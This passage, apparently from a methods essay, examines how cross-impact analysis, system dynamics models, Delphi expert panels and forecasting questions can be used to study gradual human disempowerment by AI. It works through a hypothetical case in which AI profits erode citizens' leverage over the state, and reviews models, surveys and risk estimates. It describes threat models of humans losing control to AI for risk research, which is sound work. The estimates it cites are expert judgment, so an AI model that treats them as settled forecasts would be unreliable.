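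This is good evidence that a systematic search can find futures that an experienced team has neglected, but much weaker evidence that those futures were likely. Schweizer pointed out in 2010 that global emissions had recently followed the IPCC's highest rates, so her result looked prescient. But a future that is consistent under one decade's judgments can lose support when prices change, as RCP8.5 partly did when renewables became cheap, and scores about AI may go out of date even faster.

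Most published uses of CIB concern energy, climate and sustainability. Among broader uses, the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* comes closest to structural risk. The institute treats whole global systems as descriptors to study how trouble in one affects the others. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses AI as part of the method, to simulate experts. Simulated panels could fill in many tables cheaply, though models trained on similar writing might share blind spots.

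### Guesses with numbers attached

An obvious objection is that the scores are guesses, and combining guesses doesn't produce knowledge. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) recommended CIB for the next round of climate scenarios but warned that the worldviews of the people who fill in the table influence the results, and that the formal procedure can hide this influence. A group's agreed score may reflect only a majority vote or the opinion of its most powerful member.

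Scoring in pairs also misses effects that depend on a third factor. Suppose a legal right to a human decision protected citizens well in a state funded by wages but did little in one funded by AI profits, because the government could ignore the courts with little consequence. A single score for the law's influence on leverage can't express that difference. Analysts can add descriptors to get around the problem, but they usually stop at 10 to 20 because each addition requires many more judgments.

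Defenders of the method reply that a story contains the same guesses without listing them. The exercises above largely support this. CFG says its open-weights exclusion removed the futures without misuse, but its notation removes the futures with failed guardrails. Readers can catch this error because CFG wrote the rule down, and they can check Kilian and colleagues' pairs with a calculator. Finding an equivalent problem in a narrative takes much longer because someone must first extract and number its claims.

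That defence works only if analysts publish the scores with the reasons for them and show how the result changes when the scores do. Without the table, a result such as "two of eight futures are consistent" would be more misleading than a story, because it looks like a measurement. Analysts who dislike the result can also adjust the scores until it changes, so they should settle the scores before running the calculation.

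They should also ask a sceptic to fill in a separate table. Someone who shared Jedlička's view that people will resist might argue that losing wage taxes would alarm citizens into organising, and score AI profits' influence on leverage at 0. With cheap AI included, the future in which citizens keep their leverage would then survive without any ties, alongside the one in which they lose it. The sceptic and the first analyst would be two points apart on a single score, and could look for evidence about countries whose revenue had moved away from wages.

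## Mapping feedback: causal loop diagrams and system dynamics

Even if the two analysts agreed on how strongly AI profits weaken citizens, their table wouldn't show how long the weakening takes or whether anything stops it. In system dynamics, practitioners draw the feedback loops between causes, attach an equation to each cause, and run the equations on a computer to see how the whole system behaves over time. The method suits gradual disempowerment because Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is about feedback. They argue that losses of influence in one domain cause losses in the others.

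### Reading a causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram consists of variables joined by arrows, and each arrow has a sign. A plus sign on the arrow from A to B means that when A rises, B ends up higher than it would otherwise have been, and when A falls, B ends up lower. A minus sign means that B moves the opposite way.

A plus sign on an arrow means that two variables change in the same direction, not that they are growing. If a benefit office has fewer trained officials and they overturn fewer AI rulings, the arrow from officials to overturned rulings has a plus sign, although both are falling. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) notes that this confuses many students. Some teachers write S for "same" and O for "opposite" instead.

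A closed chain of arrows is a feedback loop, and the number of minus signs in it determines its type. Each minus sign reverses a change as it travels round the loop, so two cancel out. With an even number of minus signs (or none), the change comes back in its original direction and amplifies itself, so the loop is reinforcing. With an odd number, the change comes back reversed, so the loop is balancing.

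A double stroke across an arrow marks a delay. Delays matter most in balancing loops, because a correction that arrives years late responds to a situation that no longer exists.

### The tax-base case as a diagram

The tax-base case contains at least five loops:

| Loop | Chain of causes | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | AI use by firms → (+) revenue from AI profits → (−) citizens' leverage → (−) laws that favour AI companies → (+) AI use by firms | 2 | Reinforcing |
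| Lost skills | Decisions delegated to AI → (−) officials' skill → (−) decisions delegated to AI | 2 | Reinforcing |
| Elections | Decisions delegated to AI → (+) voters' complaints → (+) legal limits on delegation → (−) decisions delegated to AI | 1 | Balancing |
| Strikes | AI use by firms → (+) fear of job losses → (+) pressure from strikes → (−) AI use by firms | 1 | Balancing |
| Courts | Decisions delegated to AI → (+) appeals → (+, after a delay) orders for human decisions → (−) decisions delegated to AI | 1 | Balancing |

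The loops also affect each other. As revenue from AI profits grows, a strike costs the treasury less, so the diagram should have a minus arrow from that revenue to strike pressure. This creates a sixth loop, in which AI use raises AI revenue, the revenue reduces strike pressure, and lower pressure allows more AI use. The loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Strike pressure is now part of both this loop, which speeds up automation, and an earlier one that restrains it.

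Drawing the diagram makes it harder to forget opposition, which was Jedlička's complaint about the gradual scenarios. But the diagram can't show which loops will dominate because its arrows, unlike cross-impact scores, don't indicate strength. The arrow for the courts would look the same whether they overturned one ruling in a thousand or banned automated rulings altogether. Three balancing loops therefore don't necessarily outweigh two reinforcing ones, and Jedlička and Kulveit could agree on every arrow and still expect opposite outcomes.

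### Stocks and flows

A modeller has to separate stocks from flows to compare the loops. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of experienced case officers. A flow is the rate at which something adds to or drains a stock, such as the number of officers trained or leaving each year.

People easily confuse stocks with flows. Suppose the benefit office has 1,000 experienced officers, a tenth of them leave each year, and the office trains 60 new ones a year. It has 960 officers after one year, about 740 after ten, and eventually settles at 600, where departures equal recruits. Every year the minister could truthfully announce 60 new officers while the office was heading for a 40% loss of staff. In Sahoo's equation, described earlier, human capacity is a stock with outflows and no inflow, so it could only fall.

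A simulation starts with the initial stocks, calculates every flow over a short period, updates the stocks, and repeats. Simulation is necessary because a loop's strength changes as the stocks change. In the tax-base case, for example, strikes are powerful in year 3 and weak in year 15. Few people could work out the combined effect of six such loops from a diagram.

### A model of AI governance

WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, describe a simulation of this kind that they built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. It traces how AI development causes public harm, how harm leads to regulation, and how regulation slows development. They arranged it in three layers:

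- **Reality** contains the technology and the market.
- **Perception** contains present harms and expected future ones.
- **Response** contains industry lobbying, activism and public concern, which together shape domestic and international rules. Those rules then act on the first layer.

In the core loops, advances in AI capabilities lead to better tools and more investment, which lead to further advances. Safety research also benefits from better AI, but has to keep up with it. Growing harm and loss of control provoke public grievance, which leads to regulation. Activists speed up this response, while vested interests obstruct it.

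The team began by building directly in Insight Maker, a simulation tool, and ended up with detailed subsystems that didn't connect. They made progress once they wrote "causal stories", each a plain-English account of one feedback loop. Some members looked for research that supported or contradicted the stories, while others turned the stories into mind maps and then into equations. They kept a variable only if it helped complete a loop in one of the stories. This resembles the earlier method of breaking narratives into numbered claims, except that the claims must also connect.

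Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means "full AGI", the point at which many of the model's assumptions stop working. Using one scale simplifies the arithmetic, but it is unclear what half of AGI means, or whether 0.6 is twice as much capability as 0.3. The scale also forces the modellers to treat events such as scandals and accidents as a continuous "incident rate".

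WillPetillo and colleagues' main finding is that pressure for regulation passes through many steps, with some loss and delay at each. If each of five steps passed on 80% of the pressure (an invented figure), only about a third would reach the legislature. They conclude that even light transparency laws could be valuable if they shorten the chain. This seems right for accidents and scandals. It is less helpful for gradual disempowerment, because the chain starts with harm that people resent. In the tax-base case, delegation shortens queues and the public services are good, so people may have little to resent.

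The team treats the diagram as the main product and uses the simulated curves to check its consistency. They have not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the inputs across reasonable ranges to see whether the results hold. Until they do, nobody can tell which results depend on a few chosen numbers.

### When a correction is fast enough

A much smaller model by the same team shows what simulation adds to a diagram. It has a capacity that feeds on itself and a limiter that grows in response to the gap between them. The team describes its behaviour in words, and the following equations are a reconstruction that fits the description:

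dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L)

*C* is the capacity, here the role of AI in the economy and the state, and *L* is the part of that capacity that institutions control. The gap, *C* − *L*, is AI that nobody effectively controls. *a* is how fast the gap produces more capacity, and *k* is how fast it produces more control. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap grows at the rate *a* − *k*. It shrinks if *k* is larger than *a* and grows exponentially if *a* is larger.

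Suppose C = 1 and L = 0 at the start, a = 0.3, and time is in years:

| k | What capacity does | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Levels off at 3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | Grows in a straight line | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | Grows exponentially | 6.2 | 20.2 |

All three runs have the same diagram. Only the ratio of *k* to *a* determines the shape of the curve, while the starting values affect how high it goes and how soon.

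In the last row, control also grows exponentially, from 0 to 12.8 after twenty years, but the gap still widens to 7.4. Anyone who counted new AI laws or newly trained inspectors would report steady progress. When institutions correct themselves more slowly than AI spreads, institutional activity is therefore poor evidence that control is keeping up, and it is better to measure the gap.

Even if institutions are faster than AI, that may not be enough. When *k* exceeds *a*, capacity levels off at 1 + a/(k − a), which is 31 when a = 0.3 and k = 0.31. If citizens lost their leverage for good once capacity passed 5, institutions would need a *k* above 0.375 to prevent that loss.

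The small model also holds *k* constant. That assumption may not hold, because if control depends on citizens' leverage, as in the gradual disempowerment argument, it should weaken as AI spreads. If *k* starts at 0.45 and falls by 0.02 a year, the gap shrinks to a low of 0.57 in the middle of year 7, returns to its original size in year 15 and reaches 2.7 in year 20. Government reviewers in year 7 would find the policy working and might recommend leaving it unchanged.

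### The Limits to Growth

The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) describes the best-known simulation of slow change on a world scale. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a model, World3, with about a hundred causal links between population, capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution, and ran it from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in people's values or in how the economy works, industry grows by depleting its resources. Extracting what remains takes more and more capital, until investment can't replace worn-out equipment and industry collapses, along with farming and services. Population keeps rising for a while, because people take time to adjust family size, and then falls.

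The team argued that the structure of the loops matters more than the exact numbers. Different data might change the date of a collapse but would rarely produce a different outcome. For example, because there were hardly any global data on how pollution shortens lives, the team tried several possible curves. They found that the overall pattern barely changed, and kept a cautious guess. They wrote that the exact timing of events in the run was "not meaningful".

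Critics found that small changes to some parameters could alter the results of the Limits to Growth model considerably. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) reports that a researcher who repeated their tests confirmed the sensitivity but still got overshoot and collapse each time. Doubling the resources in the model doesn't prevent collapse, because pollution then causes it.

Several researchers have since compared the runs with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008, 2012 and 2014 that the standard run fitted best of the three he tested. Branderhorst compared four runs of the model's 2004 version with data available in 2019, and all four fitted closely. Of the two that fitted best, one ends in a sharp collapse caused by pollution, and the other in a moderate decline because rapid technical progress limits the damage. The run in which welfare stays high fitted least well.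 For several variables, the four runs diverge significantly only after 2020.

Decades of agreement with the data are therefore good evidence for World3's description of growth, but weak evidence about what happens after growth ends. The capacity-and-limiter model has the same problem. After one year, capacity is 1.28 in the run that levels off and 1.32 in the run that grows exponentially. No official statistics on AI's role in society would be precise enough to distinguish the two, yet after twenty years capacity in the exponential run is seven times as high.

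Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) refitted the model in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, using a computer to adjust 35 parameters to match eight sets of data covering up to 50 years. The total error fell by 18%, and the new run still ended in collapse. But the error for human welfare doubled, and the best-fitting parameters included a labour-force participation rate of 102%, which is impossible. A model with that many adjustable parameters can fit the data better by using unrealistic values.

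Nebel and colleagues date the collapse to between 2024 and 2030 but warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable. They also consider the model's relationships valid only while the curves are rising, since people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. This limit would matter even more for a model of gradual disempowerment, because its data would come from years when citizens still had leverage, and the disputed question is what they would do as they lost it.

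Checking a model against data also can't settle which outcomes count as bad. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that researchers have paid less attention to the value judgments built into World3's scenarios than to the model's accuracy. Two modellers with identical curves for the tax-base case could still disagree about whether year 20 is a collapse or a success.

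### Do numbers make guesses look settled?

The economist William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that World2, Jay Forrester's forerunner of World3, was measurement without data. The complaint applies less to World3 because, as Branderhorst notes, its team used historical data when setting its numerical values. It applies more to models of AI governance, which could produce a value of 0.62 for citizens' leverage in 2041 even though nobody knows how to measure it.

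The Club of Rome report anticipated this objection, and its reply resembles the defence of cross-impact scores. Politicians who decide without a model rely on the same incomplete information, but they combine it by intuition, and others can't easily check their assumptions. WillPetillo and colleagues add that, in their experience, being precise increased their doubts. They became uncomfortable with assumptions they had never examined once they had to calculate with them, and their list of known unknowns grew.

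Both replies are persuasive when applied to the people who build a model, but less so when applied to a minister who sees only the final graph. The 1972 team sensibly left the numbers off the vertical axes of its graphs so that readers would look at the shapes. A modeller of the tax-base case could do the same and show several runs together, including some in which citizens keep their leverage.

When its simulation produced an implausible outcome, the AI Safety Camp team treated this as a sign that the model's logic needed rechecking. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it lets the modellers' expectations influence the result. A team convinced that citizens will lose their leverage would look for errors in every run where citizens recover and accept the other runs with little checking. As with cross-impact scores, it helps to set the rules for revision in advance and to involve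 a sceptic.

### Diagrams of AI at work and of AI advice

Most recent causal loop diagrams of AI's effects on society are qualitative. For example, Hong, Liu and Wang (2026) interviewed 16 young technology workers in China and used the interviews to map feedback loops. In one reinforcing loop, automation raises productivity, managers come to expect more, and workers use AI more to keep up. In a balancing loop, the extra tasks worsen workers' attitudes and they rely on AI less. The balancing effect takes time, which Hong and colleagues think explains why early, enthusiastic accounts miss the burnout that follows.

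Each loop draws on 12 or 13 of the 16 interviews, which is decent evidence that these workers experience the links but little evidence of how strong the links are. Hong and colleagues nevertheless forecast three lasting outcomes for workers: empowerment, overload and control. They also write that their diagram is conceptual and that a stock-and-flow simulation remains to be done, so the three outcomes are best treated as hypotheses. *Societal Change in the Age of AI* (2026) combines a literature review with six expert consultations, maps loops across investment, inequality and security, and concludes that social inclusion is a critical stabilising force. Its diagram is also unquantified, so it can show that inclusion counteracts the risks, but not that the effect is strong enough to stabilise the system.

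*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a loop closer to gradual disempowerment. Companies train language models on records of human behaviour, people act on the models' advice, and later models learn from that behaviour. If the advice makes people's decisions more alike, the next training data will be more alike, and so will the next advice. Every link is positive, so the loop is reinforcing. Companies can filter machine-written text out of their training data, but that doesn't help if the advice has already changed the people who write the rest.

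Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that there is evidence that people who use the same model produce more similar stories and ideas, but nobody has yet studied the full loop. It is also unclear how often people adopt AI advice without checking it. Distrust of algorithms, personalised systems and a wider variety of models could all weaken the effect. The loop would also become hard to detect, because researchers would eventually have no group free of AI influence for comparison.

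### Diagrams drawn by AI

AI models can now draw causal loop diagrams from text. Schoenberg and colleagues tested 11 language models on 24 short texts about invented things with nonsense names, so the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each text contained sentences such as "the more of these there are, the fewer of those", and the model had to extract every arrow and its sign. On average, the models passed about half of the tests. GPT-4o found every link but failed 14 tests, always because it made the same mistake as students and marked a link as negative, rather than positive, when two quantities fall together.

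Newer models are much better at this. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, report that seven models from Google and Anthropic passed between 83% and 100% of the same kind of test. A harder task tested whether the models, given a background text about a real situation, included the causes that experts consider essential in their diagrams. None of the seven passed more than one of the three tests when drawing causal loop diagrams. The best scored 43% at finding and fixing errors in models with equations, but all seven scored between 71% and 100% at explaining such errors in words.

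Three tests are too few to say much about causal reasoning, and the labs have since released stronger models. Still, the results suggest that an analyst who has already written out the causal stories for the tax-base case can probably let an AI turn them into a diagram, then check the signs. Asking an AI which loops to include is riskier, and omitting a loop does more damage than getting a sign wrong, because a missing balancing loop makes the loss of influence look inevitable.

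## Asking experts: elicitation and Delphi studies

Modellers have no measurement of how strongly AI profits weaken citizens, so the numbers in a cross-impact table or a simulation usually come from someone's judgment. Expert elicitation means collecting such judgments by a fixed procedure, so that the result depends less on who speaks first or has the most senior title. The best-known procedure is the Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which each expert sees the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

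### How Delphi and IDEA work

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s. In an early exercise, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the largest estimate was only about twice the smallest, but nobody knows whether the estimates had become more accurate.

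A typical study has five steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel and write the questions.
2. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. Each expert keeps or revises the original answer.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4, usually once or twice, and combine the final answers.

Anonymity should stop junior experts from deferring to senior ones and let people change their minds without embarrassment. Repeated rounds let experts learn from each other's reasons and clear up misunderstandings. If one expert takes "loss of leverage" to mean cancelled elections and another takes it to mean ineffective strikes, their estimates will differ because they are answering different questions, and the comments should reveal this. But seeing the group's median can pull people towards it even when they have learned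 nothing new.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts talk to each other. For example, the question might be how many case officers the benefit office in the tax-base case will employ in year 10. Each expert investigates the evidence and privately gives a lowest plausible number, a highest plausible number and a best guess. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion, which might reveal that one expert had counted part-time staff. The experts make a second private estimate, and the facilitator aggregates the results with a formula. The experts don't have to agree, so the results still reflect any disagreement that remains after the discussion.

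### Evidence on accuracy

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. This is fairly good evidence for the procedure, although many of the experiments used students answering almanac questions rather than experts making forecasts.

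The usual explanation for the improvement is that people who know less change their answers more, so the group moves towards its better-informed members. The feedback people get between rounds also matters. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who read each other's reasons revised their answers less often than people who saw only the median, but when they did revise, they were more likely to improve their answers.

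That explanation assumes that people stand firm because they know more. On a question such as whether citizens will lose their leverage, those who stand firm may instead be more committed to a theory. A panel could then converge on the view of its most stubborn members, and no later result would expose the mistake.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of a loss of leverage at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is about 20% and the median is 10%. Another way to combine the estimates is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds here are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The cube root of their product, 1/891, is about 0.104, which converts to a probability of about 9%.

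Changing one expert's answer affects the three rules very differently:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 18% |

The mean of the three experts' estimates barely changes when a sceptic becomes a hundred times more sceptical, but an alarmed expert can raise it a lot. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both, and the median to neither. The mean makes sense if exactly one of the experts has the right model and nobody knows which. The geometric mean is arguably better if they are all reading the same evidence with some error. Under deep uncertainty it is hard to say which description fits, so organisers should publish the individual estimates and let readers try several ways of combining them.

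### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used a Delphi study to compare 24 risks, several of them structural. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals, a public sign-up form and professional networks. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through referrals, 163 completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

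The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them. Between rounds they saw each other's anonymous comments and histograms of the group's answers. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. For example, 127 claimed expertise in loss of human agency, 80 in power centralisation, 68 in competitive dynamics and 66 in inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer.

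For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale "intangible" harm such as global democratic collapse. They did this once for business as usual, in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations". Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies.

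Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Two risks that are easy to picture as events compare with two structural ones as follows:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
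| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

Experts put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11%, even with mitigations. For loss of human agency, the category closest to gradual disempowerment, they put it between 5% and 10% with mitigations.

The event-like risks have higher averages, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily change. The intervals also account only for chance variation in which experts answered, so they would be just as narrow if the whole field were wrong in the same direction.

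With mitigations, the estimate for power centralisation fell by 7 points and the estimate for competitive dynamics by 10. One expert explained that power centralisation persists because the companies developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. The competition figure is harder to interpret because the survey defined that risk as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Such a race could cause a catastrophic cyberattack, so two experts could classify the same catastrophe under different risks. Consistent with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, the 16.6% estimate measures a structural cause but gives little indication of how many of its effects would occur without a discrete event.

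All these percentages are means. If eight out of ten experts gave a risk a 2.5% chance of catastrophe and the other two gave it 40%, the mean would be 10%, the median 2.5% and the geometric mean of odds about 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, so the count of 18 risks might be much lower if the estimates were combined differently. They have published the data, so anyone can check this.

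The study also ranks risks by expected severity, the average of the five severity levels (numbered 1 to 5) weighted by their probabilities. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic scores 2.55. This method treats every step on the scale as equally large, so a risk certain to do substantial harm scores 3, as does one with even odds of negligible and catastrophic harm. Power centralisation scored 3.47 and weapons and cyberattacks 3.49, but such close scores could come from very different distributions.

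*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's own summary, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Dam engineers, who use such frameworks, can check their estimates against a record of dam failures, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief and treat 10% as a reference level for comparing risks. They also warn against adding up the 18 risks. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely, but the experts never estimated that figure and the risks are probably correlated.

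Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap may come from different definitions, since Saeri and colleagues use a threshold of 1 million deaths and cite a tournament threshold of 800 million.

### Deaths, dollars and lost influence

The survey didn't require a catastrophic outcome to be an event, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the study defined it as "an event". Losses could build up over the five years, so in that respect the scale can register slow harm. Some experts explicitly worked with a threshold of $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion by the end.

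It doesn't measure lost influence very well, though. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* lists ten areas of harm, including human rights, democratic norms and privacy, and experts were to use the highest level that applied in any of them. In the tax-base case, elections continue, nobody suppresses votes and the treasury stays full. An expert judging by democratic norms could reasonably choose "negligible", which covers everything from no impact to minor violations. An expert judging by financial loss could choose "catastrophic" once automation had cost workers $100 billion in wages, even if a state dividend had replaced every dollar. Neither rating measures whether citizens can still change the budget.

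The experts' comments show that this happened in practice. One pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries losing a year of work would count as a catastrophe, although that could happen on the way to a flourishing future. For power centralisation, another justified a chance of severe harm by describing large AI companies driving valuable start-ups out of business and wiping out their investors, which is a financial loss to wealthy people. For loss of human agency, one expert cited suicides among people who depend on chatbots for emotional support, while another cited gradual disempowerment and gave it a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The average for each risk combines estimates of these quite different harms.

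Experts also disagreed about where the present falls on the scale. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cause far more than $20 billion of damage a year. If everyone had read the scale that way, the average for weapons and cyberattacks would have been close to 100%.

Adding intangible harms was still better than counting only deaths and dollars, because "authoritarian lock-in" at least covers a loss of influence, though a dramatic form of it. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in may belong with more than 100 million deaths, not 1 million, and that experts may find it easier to picture security disasters than gradual social change. A scale for gradual disempowerment would need a separate column with observable levels, like those in the 2050 backcast. A severe level might be that officials can no longer write a budget without AI, and a catastrophic level might be that three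 elected governments in a row have failed to change it.

### What five years leaves out

Saeri and colleagues chose five years because it was short enough for experts to draw on visible trends but long enough for AI to change a great deal. They thought a horizon of 10 to 15 years would add much more uncertainty without making the results clearly more useful. Five years is sensible for cyberattacks, but in the first five years of the tax-base case, labour taxes fall only from 60% to 50% of revenue and a strike can still stop benefit payments. Even someone who fully accepted the gradual disempowerment argument could therefore put the chance of catastrophe by year 5 at zero.

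A low five-year figure could therefore mean that experts think a slow loss won't happen, or that it will happen later. It also doesn't show whether the next five years matter. One panellist expected that loss of human agency would be neglected in that period, but suspected that all the leverage for avoiding the worst outcomes might be in those years. In the backcast, too, the last chance for a legal guarantee comes 13 years before the end-state.

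Organisers could ask for the chance of a loss by 2030, 2040 and 2050, and separately for the chance that, by each date, people will have missed their last realistic opportunity to prevent it. Answers for the later dates would be less reliable, but they would address the risk in question.

### Weighting experts by their record

One way to improve a panel is to give more weight to its better judges. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, they give a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true answer. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of 20 answers. An expert whose ranges contain only ten is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

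Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in 2017 on 33 studies, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting did better than treating experts equally in 26 of the 33. The gain came from narrower ranges, and the weighted panels were somewhat less well calibrated on the held-out questions.

Seed questions should resemble the real one, and nobody has a set of societies that did or didn't lose influence to AI. Analysts have a few substitutes:

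- **Slow quantities that will soon be known**, such as next year's labour-tax share or the number of case officers. They test knowledge of the right institutions, but someone can predict next year's staffing well and still misjudge 2050.
- **Historical cases**, such as how tax revenue or strike activity changed after a country began to live on oil. Experts may know the answers already, and oil is only a rough analogy.
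- **Coherence.** An expert who rates a detailed story as more likely than its own ending has broken the conjunction rule, whatever the truth turns out to be.
- **Predicting other experts.** Some researchers score people on how well they guess a separate panel's median. This rewards careful thought if the other panel is accurate and conformity if it isn't.

These could justify discounting experts who fail several of them badly, but none would justify giving one expert ten times another's weight on gradual disempowerment.

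### How social scientists have done

Gradual disempowerment is mostly a question about society, so social scientists seem the natural people to ask. The Forecasting Collaborative, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, tested how well they forecast social change in two tournaments and published the results in 2023. In the first, 86 teams received historical data and forecast monthly changes over a year in areas such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. In the second, 120 teams made forecasts after six months of new data.

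On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical models, such as one that predicts the next value will equal the last, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the topic, came from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. This suggests choosing panellists for their knowledge of tax administration or labour relations rather than for eminence in social science generally.

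A one-year contest favours models that predict no change, because most social trends move little in a year. In the tax-base case, a no-change model would be wrong by 2 percentage points after one year and by 40 after twenty. The result is therefore weak evidence that experts can't foresee a slow decline. But it is hardly encouraging, since forecasts usually get worse over longer horizons.

University of Waterloo's *The tournament* describes a later contest in which experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) made predictions one, two and twenty years ahead about public health, war, the economy and the climate. They began in 2022 and made new predictions in 2023 and 2024, with feedback on how they had ranked. The first twenty-year forecasts can't be checked until 2042.

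### AI models as panellists

Recruiting busy experts for three rounds takes months, and researchers have begun to use AI for parts of the work. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out a Futures Wheel to widen the list of consequences. In this exercise, participants start from a development and repeatedly ask what would happen next. If the benefit office stops hiring case officers, for instance, fewer people can hear appeals, and then claimants may stop appealing.

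The agents analyzed four products, from companion chatbots already in wide use to a purely conceptual "death app". In 30 runs per product, they produced between 86 and 110 consequences, which the team condensed into 27 to 47 distinct risks. In separate sessions, 42 experts and 42 laypeople named between 13 and 33 risks per product, even though some could ask an AI for suggestions. For one product, only 24% of the risks people named were systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. Specialists who rated the lists judged the experts' risks more likely than the agents'.

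These results support using AI to find consequences that a panel would overlook. They are weaker evidence that agents understand systemic risk better than people do, because the team's software also filtered the agents' output for systemic risks. A longer list of consequences also doesn't make disempowerment more probable. Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents to generate a broad range of consequences and leaving the judgment to people.

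Other researchers go further and have a language model play the whole Delphi panel, with different personas that give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. The estimates correlated with the correct answers on benchmarks at 0.91 to 0.98, and they agreed with human panels on most quantities in areas such as AI-assisted hacking and melting ice sheets. One advantage over a human panel is that an analyst can remove a piece of evidence, run the panel again and see how much the estimate changes.

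A high correlation shows that the panel ranks quantities well, but its numbers can still be wrong. If every estimate were exactly twice the true value, the correlation would be 1. And neither benchmark subject resembles a society's loss of influence.

The larger concern is shared bias. Averaging improves accuracy because independent errors partly cancel, but personas built on one model have the same training data. If *n* panellists make errors of similar size and the correlation between any two is *r*, the panel is worth only

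n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent panellists. With *r* at 0.5, a hundred personas are worth about two. Adding another thousand would make the average look more precise without bringing in any new information.

Human panels, like backcasting teams, have the same problem to a lesser degree, and AI can make it worse. Saeri and colleagues showed their experts AI-written summaries of the panel's comments next to the full comments, and a busy expert may read only the summary. If one model writes the background briefing, suggests the consequences and summarises the replies, even 272 people who have never met could make the same mistake.

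## Turning slow trends into questions that can be settled

When Saeri and colleagues asked experts about "loss of human agency", one thought of suicides among chatbot users and another of gradual disempowerment. Forecasting questions avoid this ambiguity because the person writing the question decides how it will be settled (its resolution) before anyone answers. Everyone then estimates the same thing, and people can eventually check who was right.

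Forecasters use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is clear enough to settle. They imagine a clairvoyant who can see every fact about the future, and the question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the writer meant. "Will humans lose influence over the state by 2050?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which state, whether influence means votes, money or the power to strike, and how much of it people must lose.

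### From a worry to a question

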